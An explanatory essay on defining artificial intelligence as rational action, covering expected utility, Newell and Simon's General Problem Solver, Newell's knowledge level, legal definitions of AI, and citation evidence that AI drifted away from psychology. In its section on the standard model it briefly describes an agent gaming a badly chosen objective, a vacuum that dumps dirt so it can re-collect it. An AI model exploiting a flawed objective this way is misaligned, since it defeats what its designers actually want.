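# Defining artificial intelligence as rational action, and what it did to the field's ties with psychology and cognitive science

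## What does it mean to define artificial intelligence as rational action?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build intelligent machines. Researchers have never quite agreed on what "intelligent" should mean, though the field has had its name since 1956. On one view, a machine is intelligent if it thinks or behaves as people do. On another, it is intelligent if it does well at whatever objective it has, by whatever means. Most textbooks now take the second view and define AI as the study and construction of agents that act to achieve their objectives. The choice of definition affects how much the field depends on psychology, because researchers need psychology from the start to reproduce human thought but can apparently build machines that achieve objectives without it.

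The best-known statement of the second view is in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), now in its fourth edition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, will come up often.

### Four approaches

In the book's opening section, *What Is AI?*, the two authors sort past definitions of the field by two distinctions. The first is between thought and behaviour, as some researchers look for intelligence in a system's internal reasoning and others in what the system does. The second is between human and rational, as success can mean resembling a person or meeting an ideal standard called rationality, which loosely means doing the right thing. Together these distinctions give four approaches, all of which have had followers.

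Acting humanly is the aim of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator puts written questions to a hidden respondent, and a computer passes if the interrogator cannot tell its answers from a person's. Thinking humanly is a stricter aim, since a quite different process could produce the same answers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon pursued it with their program, the General Problem Solver. They compared the order and timing of its reasoning steps with those of people working on the same problems, because correct solutions alone were not enough for them.

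The study of rational thinking goes back to Aristotle, who set out patterns of valid argument such as "Socrates is a man; all men are mortal; therefore, Socrates is mortal." The conclusion follows whether or not anyone would draw it. By 1965, programs could in principle solve any solvable problem written in logical notation. But logic requires certain knowledge, which is rare outside games and mathematics. Probability theory can handle the uncertainty, but correct thinking alone does not produce action. Russell and Norvig adopt the approach of acting rationally. Their example is a hand that jerks back from a hot stove. This reflex involves no inference, but it counts as rational because it usually works out better than a slower movement made after careful thought.

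The grid's categories overlap a little. The third edition's *Introduction* places eight definitions from other books in the grid, and one that it puts under rational thinking, Patrick Winston's from 1992, describes AI as the study of computations that make it possible to "perceive, reason, and act".

### Agents and objectives

Russell and Norvig define an agent in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the third edition of their textbook, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person has eyes and hands, while a program receives keystrokes and network packets and writes files. Even a pocket calculator qualifies, which Russell and Norvig accept because they mean the word as a tool for analysis, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. David Poole and Alan Mackworth use the term just as broadly in *What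 is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening of another leading textbook, where they count worms, thermostats and countries as agents.

The designer sets the agent's objective. *Intelligent Agents* calls this objective a "performance measure", a rule that scores the sequence of states the environment goes through. An agent is rational if, for every possible history of perceptions, it picks the action with the best expected score given that history and its initial knowledge.

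The chapter's toy example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. If there is, it sucks; if not, it moves to the other square. If each clean square earns a point at every time step, for a thousand steps, and clean squares stay clean, no other agent has a higher expected score, so this simple program is rational. If every move also loses a point, the same program is irrational, because it keeps moving between two clean squares. "Rational" in this sense describes how a machine's behaviour fits an objective and a set of circumstances, which is quite different from what the word means when people apply it to each other.

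Rational action also doesn't require luck. A man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that falls off a passing airliner did not act irrationally. Crossing a busy road without looking is irrational even if no truck comes, because looking first would have improved the person's chances of crossing safely.

### Expected utility, with an umbrella

"Expected" has an exact meaning here. A utility is a number that stands for how much an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with their probabilities as weights:

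EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

The sum is over all outcomes, and P(outcome | a) is the probability of an outcome given that the agent takes action *a*. The rational action is the one with the highest sum.

Suppose someone is going out and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, having the umbrella is worth 80 to her, and getting soaked without it is worth 0. If it stays dry, carrying the umbrella is worth 60, and leaving it at home is worth 100.

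| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected utility, 30% chance of rain | Expected utility, 40% chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 80 | 60 | 66 | 68 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 100 | 70 | 60 |

At a 30% chance of rain, taking it comes to 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66 and leaving it comes to 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70, so she should leave it at home. At 40%, taking it comes to 68 and leaving it comes to 60, so she should take it. The two choices are equal when the chance of rain is exactly one in three.

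The umbrella problem is a fairly standard classroom example. Russell and Song used it with different utilities in *Decision Networks and VPI*, a lecture for Berkeley's AI course, and added a weather forecast. At a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 70, compared with 35 for taking it. A bad forecast raises the chance of rain to 66%, and taking the umbrella is then better, at 53 compared with 34. Before seeing the forecast, an agent that plans to check it can expect 76.4 instead of 70, so checking is worth 6.4. The same kind of calculation explains why a rational agent looks before crossing a street.

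It would be easy to think that the utilities only put the outcomes in order. They have to do more than that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains with an umbrella of its own. In the example above, raise the value of getting soaked from 0 to 40. The four outcomes keep their order, but at a 40% chance of rain leaving the umbrella is now worth 76, and the advice reverses. So the numbers must also carry how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another. (Multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes nothing.)

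The usual reason for supposing that anyone's preferences fit numbers like these is a theorem that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1931 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. If an agent's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. One condition is that preferences must not be circular. *Rational Decisions*, a set of lecture slides for the textbook, gives the example of someone who prefers B to C, A to B, and C to A. She will pay a cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She then has C again, is three cents poorer, and is willing to repeat the same trades.

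The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything. According to the same slides, an agent can be entirely rational without ever representing a utility or a probability. A stored table with the right response to every situation would be enough, because rationality here depends only on how the agent acts.

### What a psychologist would ask

*Introduction to Psychology* opens by defining psychology as the scientific study of the mind and behaviour. A psychologist studying the same umbrella decision wants to know what people actually do when they hear "30% chance of rain", and how they decide. One person might weigh the chances. Another might take the umbrella whenever the sky is grey, or whenever she got wet the day before. If they all happen to leave it at 30% and take it at 40%, they score the same under the formula, but the psychologist still wants to tell them apart. That takes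 experiments that vary the forecast, time the answers, and record where people switch and what disrupts their choices.

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, AI, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* (1996, revised 2023), cognitive psychologists mainly experiment with human participants, while AI researchers mainly build computational models and experiment with those. The entry says the two methods ideally go together, but acknowledges that much important AI work on how to represent knowledge went on in relative isolation from experimental psychology.

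The usual names for the two kinds of question are normative and descriptive. A normative theory is about how one should reason or choose. A descriptive theory is about how people in fact do. Expected utility can serve as either, and economists have often used it to describe people. As a description it runs into trouble, and the best-known trouble comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 asked people to imagine two choices:

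- a certain $1 million, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing;
- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the shot at $5 million in the second. No set of utilities can make both of those choices maximise expected utility. Both options in the first choice contain an 89% chance of $1 million, and both options in the second contain an 89% chance of nothing. Without those shared parts, the two choices are identical: an 11% chance of $1 million against a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Anyone who prefers one side in the first choice should therefore prefer it in the second. In an experiment that Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported in 1974, 17 of 29 subjects did not do so. The sample was small, but other experiments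 of the period also found the effect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017). The entry concludes that expected utility still has wide support as a norm, but few researchers now regard it as an adequate description of how people choose.

That is not a contradiction, just as people's mistakes in long division don't make arithmetic wrong. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the rivals to expected utility, describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends and lists four serious challenges to it: infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, probabilities that nobody can state precisely, and aversion to risk. Aversion to risk is relevant to Allais's case, because someone who takes the certain million may care about certainty in a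 way the formula does not capture, and it is not obvious that she is making a mistake.

### The case for rational action

Russell and Norvig give two reasons for building AI on rational action. They argue that it is more general than the logical tradition's focus on correct inference, which is only one way of acting well. Recoiling from a hot stove, for example, is rational but involves no inference. They also argue, in *What Is AI?*, that rationality suits scientific development better than the human-centred approaches do. Its standard is mathematically well defined and completely general, and engineers can often work back from it to designs that provably meet it. They think this is largely impossible when the target is human behaviour. They were blunter in the *Introduction* to the second edition (2003), which describes human behaviour as adapted to one specific environment and partly the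 product of an evolutionary process that is complicated, largely unknown and still far from perfection.

This is also why they expect the two camps to work so differently. To claim that a program thinks like a person, a researcher must first find out how people think, by forming hypotheses and observing real people. So the human-centred approach has to be at least partly an empirical science. (The 2003 wording was "must be an empirical science"; later editions have "in part".) The rational approach starts from a definition, and researchers use proof and engineering, with help from statistics, control theory and economics, to establish whether a design meets it. This doesn't require human subjects.

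Russell and Norvig compare AI with flight. Engineers succeeded at flight once they stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics, and aeronautics textbooks don't define the field's goal as making machines that "fly so exactly like pigeons that they can fool even other ...". The comparison is fair but limited. Success in flight can be judged without reference to pigeons, by whether the machine stays in the air, and chess has a similarly independent test. It is much less clear that every task people want from AI has one.

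The claim about mathematical precision is also too strong. It holds for expected utility, but less well for "rational" as AI researchers use the word. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) found no unified definition of a rational agent in the field. Depending on the author, the rational decision may be the one with the best outcome, the one closest to what a person would decide, or one that is good enough and quick. The proofs are also easiest in simple environments like the two-square vacuum world. In complex environments, as Russell and Norvig themselves say, always taking the best action demands more computation than any machine has.

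### The standard model

Someone has to supply the U in the formula. Usually the designer writes down a fixed objective and the machine optimises it, an approach Russell calls the standard model. In *What Is AI?* he and Norvig point out that AI shares this model with several other fields: control theorists minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, operations researchers maximise a sum of rewards, and economists maximise utility or some measure of social welfare. In all of these fields, someone outside the calculation chooses the objective.

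A machine that optimises well will exploit whatever the person who set its objective overlooked. If a vacuum cleaner is scored by the amount of dirt it picks up, its best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back and clean it again. *Intelligent Agents* advises scoring what one wants to see in the environment, such as a clean floor, rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. That is enough for a floor, but the objective of a self-driving car is harder to specify. If its only goal is safety, it should stay in the garage. Once arriving also counts, someone has to decide how much risk a faster trip is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how hard it may brake with a passenger on board. By the fourth edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig had concluded that the standard model is probably not the right one in the long run, because it assumes that people can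 give the machine a complete and correct objective.

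## How did rational action come to define the field?

In the standard model, someone supplies the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. That division is much older than computers. Aristotle wrote that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. The doctor takes healing as the end, asks what would bring it about, then asks what would bring that about, and keeps going until he reaches something he can do straight away.

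The method gives little help when several actions might work or when none is certain to. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces how later thinkers handled these cases. In the seventeenth century, the theologian Antoine Arnauld proposed choosing the action with the highest expected value. In the eighteenth, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli measured that value in utility instead of money, because a thousand ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man. Von Neumann and Morgenstern added the consistency conditions in 1944. The complete theory of expected utility was therefore in print twelve years before AI was named, but for about the field's first three decades, most researchers did not use it.

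### People as the yardstick

Early work on machine intelligence started from human beings. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but promptly replaced it with his imitation game. He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, it would have to be settled by an opinion poll, which he considered absurd.

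Turing knew that the imitation game put machines at a disadvantage. A man pretending to be a computer would be exposed at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail the game while doing something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a man does. Turing replied that this objection did not matter if a machine could play the game well anyway. He therefore treated success at imitation as sufficient to show intelligence, but not necessary for it.

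Five years later McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for two months and ten men to study the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". They drew these abilities from people, but the word "simulate" did not commit anyone to copying human thought processes, since the proposal also uses it for one machine doing another machine's job. None of the proposal's seven topics is about utilities or choices between uncertain outcomes.

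Russell and Norvig think this interest in human faculties is the main reason why AI became a separate field at all. In the third edition's *Introduction*, they ask why the work did not simply go on under the name of control theory, operations research or decision theory, which had similar objectives. Their first answer is that AI researchers set out from the start to duplicate human faculties such as creativity and language use, and nobody in the other fields was doing that. (They add in a footnote that "computational rationality" might have been a more precise name, and a less threatening one.)

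### The General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon took the comparison with humans more seriously than anyone. They came to the Dartmouth workshop with a working program, the Logic Theorist, which could prove theorems in symbolic logic. It searched selectively, typically examining about 50 branches for its harder proofs. An exhaustive search would have had to cover a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long.

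Finding the right proofs was impressive, but Simon and Newell did not think it explained human thinking. *Human Problem Solving*, their review of where their theory stood in 1970, compares explaining thought to explaining a magic trick. A spectator who can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat still doesn't know how it got there. Likewise, a program that finds the right proofs explains human thinking only to the extent that it finds them as people do.

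Their next program was meant to meet that standard. Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, gave an early account of it. The General Problem Solver, or GPS, used a method called means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find a difference.
2. Look up an operation that tends to reduce that kind of difference.
3. If the operation can go ahead, apply it and compare again.
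4. If something stands in its way, make removing the obstacle a new goal and start again from there.

Newell and Simon gave the everyday example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between where they are and where he wants them to be is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start without a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and he can phone the shop. Aristotle's doctor reasons in much the same way, and Russell and Norvig describe GPS as an implementation of Aristotle's procedure 2,300 years later.

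Most of the actual tests were puzzles. In a 1961 paper, *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought*, Newell and Simon showed the program turning one logical expression into another. The start was "R and (if not P then Q)", and the goal was "(Q or P) and R". Leaving out the program's bookkeeping, it needed three steps:

| Difference from the goal | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of "and" | (If not P then Q) and R |
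| "If … then" where the goal has "or" | Rewrite "if not P then Q" as "P or Q" | (P or Q) and R |
| P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of "or" | (Q or P) and R |

They used protocol analysis to find out whether people work like this. The subject talks aloud while solving a problem, and the researchers transcribe the words and infer what information the subject is using and how. In the 1961 paper, the subject was an engineering student at a blackboard. He had twelve rules for manipulating strings of symbols and didn't know that they were rules of logic.

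Newell and Simon compared the student's words with a trace of GPS on the same problem. The two matched for long stretches, with the student noticing a difference, naming a rule that would remove it and trying the rule. They diverged after the student used a rule on both halves of an expression and saw that this had left one half wrong. GPS applied the rule again to the expression it had. The student went back and corrected his first use of the rule, saying that he should have changed only the left half, a step with no counterpart in GPS.

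A mismatch like this was a research result, because it showed where the theory was wrong. Simon and Newell described a strategy of collecting human data in as much detail as possible, looking for differences from the program's behavior, and changing the program to reduce them. They also ruled out processes that people are known to be incapable of, such as very rapid arithmetic. An engineer who only wanted solutions would have had no reason to exclude such processes.

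The evidence was detailed but narrow. Researchers could test a program against a transcript line by line, but each transcript came from one person, and GPS could handle only a limited class of puzzles. Simon and Newell drew more general conclusions by combining the transcripts with simpler laboratory experiments. They found that people work on such problems one step at a time, hold only a few symbols in short-term memory, and need five to ten seconds to store a new one in long-term memory.

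Simon and Newell added that they could learn little more than this about the mechanisms of thought by watching people solve problems. People adapt to the task in front of them, so what they do mostly reflects the task. Their own limits show only when the task is demanding. This was an awkward finding for psychologists, but it suggested that a researcher might predict a good deal of intelligent behaviour from the problem alone.

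### McCarthy's alternative

John McCarthy, whose name came first on the Dartmouth proposal, was never very interested in how people solve problems. In 1958 he described a hypothetical program called the Advice Taker. It would store general knowledge about the world as logical sentences and deduce from them what to do. In one of his examples, it would deduce a plan for driving to the airport from a few simple axioms. Someone could teach the program something new by adding a sentence, without changing its code.

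McCarthy's design does not depend on how a person plans a trip. His standard was whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and he later wrote that AI "does not have to confine itself to methods that are biologically observable".

The logical programme did very well for a decade. In 1965 J. A. Robinson found resolution, a uniform method of proof that suited computers, and researchers at the Stanford Research Institute used logic to plan the actions of a mobile robot, Shakey. But within about five years it was clear that resolution was too weak for robot planning and for proving theorems that people find hard. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, recalled that many in the field concluded that logic was bad for AI.

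### Newell's principle of rationality

Newell gave *The Knowledge Level* as the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, then published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1982). In it he proposed a way to predict what an agent will do without knowing anything about its internal processes. This was a surprising proposal from a man who had spent twenty years comparing programs with transcripts.

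Computer engineers describe the same machine at several levels, such as voltages, bits, and the symbols and expressions a programmer uses. At each level, they can mostly ignore the ones below. Newell proposed another level above the programmer's, called the knowledge level, where an agent has only a body, goals and knowledge. The agent follows a single law, the principle of rationality: if it knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. For example, "She knows where this restaurant is and said she'd meet me here" is a knowledge-level description. Anyone who hears it will expect her to turn up, without needing a theory of memory.

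He said that AI researchers already talked about their programs this way and that he had not invented it. For example, they explained that a chess program couldn't avoid a draw because it didn't know about repeated positions.

Newell's principle is weaker than expected utility because it links knowledge and goals to action without defining a best action. If two actions both reach the goal, the principle selects both. Newell considered the obvious repairs, such as preferring an action that serves two goals at once, ranking the goals, and calculating expected values when outcomes are uncertain. He credited these to game theory and decision theory, but denied that they lead to a principle that always determines what the agent will do. One can write down a complete set of preferences over everything that might happen, but in his view this "actually abandons the enterprise", because the preferences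 then determine the choices directly and the agent's knowledge of the world no longer explains anything.

Newell called the knowledge level "radically incomplete" because we cannot always predict what an agent will do from what it knows and wants. His example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A princess knows that a tiger is behind one door and a rival for her lover is behind the other, and she has to signal to him which one to open. We could list everything she knows and wants and still not know which door she chose. The knowledge level works well for predicting that a man can find the bedroom in his own house, but predicting whether he remembers a telephone number he has just looked up requires a model of his memory.

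So Newell moved psychology one level down rather than giving it up. But someone who cared only about building a capable machine could now state what the machine should do without mentioning psychology, and then choose any mechanism that did it. Newell and McCarthy still disagreed about the mechanism. Newell once suggested to McCarthy in public that logic was a tool for analysing what an agent knows, not for the agent to reason with, and McCarthy "denied it flat out".

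### Probability and utility

The principle of rationality did not help much with uncertainty, a practical problem that researchers had run into by then. Expert systems, the commercial success of the 1980s, were programs built from rules that specialists used. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, had about 450 rules, taken largely from interviews with doctors, and it did considerably better than junior doctors. Medical rules are rarely certain, so MYCIN's designers attached numbers called certainty factors to them and invented a way to combine the numbers. Russell and Norvig recall that certainty factors seemed at the time to fit how doctors weighed evidence.

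Probability theory was the obvious alternative, but it looked unworkable because 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient have more than a billion combinations, each of which needs a probability. In 1985 Peter Cheeseman published an article called "In Defense of Probability". In 1988 Judea Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* set out a solution, the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each fact to the facts that directly influence it. If no fact has more than three direct influences, each needs at most eight probabilities, one for every combination of the three, so 30 facts need at most 240.

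A doctor cannot decide whether to operate from a probability alone. Eric Horvitz, John Breese and Max Henrion addressed this problem in a 1988 survey of decision theory in expert systems. They argued that AI and the decision sciences had common roots, and they presented influence diagrams, which add choices and utilities to the network. A program can use these diagrams to calculate the expected utility of each treatment, as in the umbrella example.

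Horvitz and his colleague David Heckerman promoted what they called normative expert systems. These follow the laws of decision theory and, according to the third edition's *Introduction*, are not designed to imitate the thought steps of human experts. MYCIN's designers had asked doctors how they reasoned. Designers of normative systems still asked experts for facts and probabilities, but no longer treated the experts' way of combining them as the standard. Similarly, speech recognition researchers adopted a statistical method called the hidden Markov model because it worked, without claiming that human listeners use it.

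In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992), Jon Doyle, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that the economic theory of rationality should play as large a role in AI as logic did. Logic determines which conclusions are permissible, he argued, but not which are worth drawing. The only guidance he could find in it was "If it's sound, do it!", and a machine that followed this advice would make many worthless inferences. Adding goals was not enough, because a goal marks some outcomes as wanted but does not rank them, and most realistic tasks involve trade-offs, if only between a good answer and a quick one. Doyle conceded that nobody could apply the economic theory directly because it requires too much information and computation, a point he credited to Simon's work on "bounded rationality" in the 1950s.

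In 1992 he also noted in passing that the preferences a machine acts on can differ from those of its user, its designer or a bystander, for example because the designer made a mistake. Few people took up this distinction then, but Russell's later criticism of the standard model starts from it.

Another critic of logic and expert systems, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, attacked the belief that building a useful robot meant encoding knowledge about the world. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a history by Michael Wooldridge, calls him the most influential critic of the period. Brooks wasn't arguing for expected utility, but his objection also drew attention to whether a whole machine acts well in its surroundings.

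### The textbook and the formula

Russell and Norvig made the intelligent agent the unifying theme of the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995. This gave them one frame for search, logic, probability, learning and robotics, which had often been separate subjects with their own methods. In the preface to a later edition, they called their subtitle, *A Modern Approach*, a "rather empty phrase" for this attempt at synthesis, and apologised to people whose subfields had become harder to recognise.

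The purest version of the definition came in 2007 from Shane Legg, who later co-founded the company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They collected definitions of intelligence, many of them from psychologists, and condensed what these had in common into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned the sentence into a formula:

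Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.

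The factor in front of V gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes a 10-bit program to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent therefore scores well if it copes with many simple environments, but scores almost nothing if it excels at one complicated game and fails everywhere else.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Both problems limit its use as a test for actual machines. Unlike the study of the engineering student at his blackboard, the definition ignores how an agent arrives at its actions, so a person, a program and a lookup table that act alike receive the same score. The goals come from the environment, and the formula does not measure whether they are worth achieving.

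### Definitions in law

Governments adopted much of this view, but not all of it. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission noted that intelligence is a vague concept and that AI researchers mostly rely on rationality instead. Its definition, which matches the rational-agent definition almost word for word, described systems that perceive their environment and act by "deciding the best action(s) to take to achieve the given goal".

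The definition that became law is looser. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a definition in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The revised version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which can influence physical or virtual environments. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has nearly the same wording.

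| | EU expert group, 2019 | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023, and EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | A given, complex goal | Objectives that humans define | Explicit or implicit objectives |
| Perception | Perceives its environment | Not mentioned | Receives input |
| Action | Acts in the physical or digital world | Predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence environments | Outputs that can influence environments |
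| Standard of success | The best action for the goal | None | None |

The current texts still describe an agent, with an objective, an input and an effect on an environment, but they leave out the standard of rationality. A system that pursues its objective badly still counts as an AI system. This makes sense in a law, because legislators want to regulate bad systems too. The 2023 revision also dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives. That change suits systems that learn from data, whose objectives nobody may have written down in full, but it fits the standard model less well.

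The American defence authorisation act for 2019 has a five-part definition of artificial intelligence that covers both systems "designed to think or act like a human" and systems "designed to act rationally".

### When did the definition win?

Russell has given different accounts of when rational action came to define the field. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he writes that early researchers pursued several definitions, including the emulation of human behaviour and the capacity for logical reasoning, and that a consensus on rational agents emerged "in recent decades". In *What Is AI?* (2020), he and Norvig write that the rational-agent approach has prevailed throughout most of the field's history. In his 2022 essay, he dates the standard model to the field's inception but says that some early research aimed at emulating human cognition before rationality "won out".

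The record supports the 2017 version if a rational agent is one that maximises expected utility. Doyle was still arguing for that idea in 1992, and the only notable early exceptions he named to its neglect were I. J. Good's 1962 work on chess, G. Anthony Gorry's 1968 work on diagnosis, and two 1977 papers on choosing strategies. Similarly, according to the *Introduction* to the textbook's third edition, AI developed for many years "along entirely separate paths" from economics and operations research, partly because rational decisions looked too complex to compute. Its section on the emergence of intelligent agents starts in 1995.

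The 2020 sentence is defensible in a looser sense, since most early programs did take a goal and look for a way to reach it. Russell and Norvig show that they mean it loosely when they go on to say that the rational agents of the early decades rested on logic. The word "agent" was also in use before 1995. Konolige (1981), a researcher at SRI, the successor to the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to build a computer agent that could plan in a world with other planning agents, and called this a major goal of AI research.

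But the loose sense is too broad. GPS also took a goal and looked for a way to reach it, and Newell and Simon built it to think as people do. The third edition credits GPS with implementing Aristotle's theory of rational action, and a few pages later describes it as probably the first program in the "thinking humanly" tradition. If GPS belongs to both traditions, the prevalence of goal-seeking programs in the 1960s can't show that either was ahead.

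"Consensus" is a little strong even for recent decades. Russell and Norvig themselves report that in the 2000s several founders, including McCarthy and Minsky, complained that researchers kept improving programs for single tasks such as chess or driving. These founders wanted a return to what Simon had called "machines that think, that learn and that create". McCarthy wanted programs to have the breadth of human ability, which the Dartmouth proposal had promised and which a program can lack while acting perfectly rationally at chess. He had never wanted to copy people, so he was not complaining that AI had lost touch with psychology.

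## Did the definition separate artificial intelligence from psychology?

Many others have made that complaint. They usually claim that AI and psychology drifted apart, that the rational-agent definition caused the drift, and that the result was harmful. There is good evidence for the drift, but much weaker evidence that the definition caused it, and hardly anyone has tried to measure the harm.

### What AI researchers cite

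The longest record is in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (2019), where Frank, Wang and colleagues traced AI research from 1950 onwards using the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers and their references. They found that early AI researchers drew strongly on philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Psychology is missing from that list, but *evolution of AI*, a summary by coauthor Iyad Rahwan on his website, includes "the diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science" among the main trends.

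According to a blog post, *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology* (2024), one of the paper's charts shows that AI's citations of psychology peaked in the mid-1960s and then fell steadily until 1990, while citations of mathematics rose throughout. These dates are one reader's estimates from the chart. The post's title also overstates this reading, because a decline that ends in 1990 doesn't mean that citations stopped.

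The figures are more exact for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) sorted the 3.1 million citations in about 77,000 papers from the field's main archive into 23 fields, using software that labels a paper correctly 86% of the time. Computer science received 81.8% of the citations, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%. Psychology's share of citations is about five percentage points higher in the average field than in NLP.

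They also measured how widely NLP researchers spread their citations:

Diversity = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is the share of citations that goes to each field. The score is 0 if every citation goes to one field, 0.5 if citations are split evenly between two, and about 0.96 if they are split evenly between all 23. The paper's abstract reports a fall from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but in the body of the paper 0.31 is the score for incoming citations, which other researchers make to NLP papers. The score for what NLP researchers themselves cite fell by 0.18, or about 30%, between 1980 and 2020. This is still a large drop, especially as the average for all 23 fields rose by 0.08.

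It is less clear that psychology in particular lost ground. Computer science's share of NLP citations grew from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020, so the share of all other fields fell from 46% to 17%. Psychology's share of the citations outside computer science rose steeply, but it would have had to grow to about 2.7 times its 1990 level to keep psychology's share of all citations constant. Linguistics clearly lost ground, falling from 60.3% of the citations outside computer science in 2000 to 26.9% in 2020.

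Counts that run to 2024 don't show the drift continuing. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences since 2000. Their abstract says that AI has come to rely more on other disciplines, but their own measure of the range of disciplines that AI papers cite stayed largely flat in all five subfields they compared. Machine learning researchers took about 30% of their citations from statistical subjects. NLP researchers leaned on linguistics, cognitive neuroscience and experimental psychology. (The subject labels need some caution. According to the same data, research on web search takes over 80% of its citations from computational mechanics, which is hard to believe.)

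AI researchers don't cite each other very widely either. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that between 2015 and 2024, researchers in NLP, machine learning and computer vision each cited their own area 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would have if they had chosen papers without regard to area. Vision researchers cited machine learning about as often as chance would predict, and nearly all the other citation rates between areas were well below that. If language researchers rarely cite vision researchers, their neglect of psychology may be due as much to ordinary specialisation as to any view about the mind.

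### What happened to cognitive science

According to *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn*, most historians agree that American psychologists increasingly stressed the value of results from AI, linguistics and neuroscience during the 1960s and 1970s. If the blog post's dates are right, AI researchers were turning away from psychology during the same period.

The journal *Cognitive Science* first appeared in 1977. Two of its four founders came from AI, and the other two were psychologists with leanings towards AI. The balance didn't last. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, reports that psychologists wrote about a quarter of the papers in sample issues from 1978 and over half in 2008. She also cites an analysis by R. P. Cooper of the fields that authors named when they submitted papers. Between the early 2000s and the late 2010s, the share from AI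 and computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6%. Psychology's share fell too, but only from 78.0% to 70.7%. (Authors could name more than one field.)

Gentner, a psychologist, was replying to Rafael Núñez and colleagues, who had argued earlier that year that cognitive science had failed. In their view, its founders had intended it to have a cohesive subject matter and integrated theories, and it had developed neither. When Gentner asked two of the founders, Don Norman replied that he had "most definitely" never expected a single coherent view of cognition, and Allan Collins said they had just thought that AI, psychology and computational linguistics were addressing related issues and that a shared journal would be useful. Gentner therefore disagrees that the field failed, but she agrees with Núñez and colleagues that psychology has become far too dominant in it. A joint science of the mind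 with few AI researchers can't do much to connect AI and psychology.

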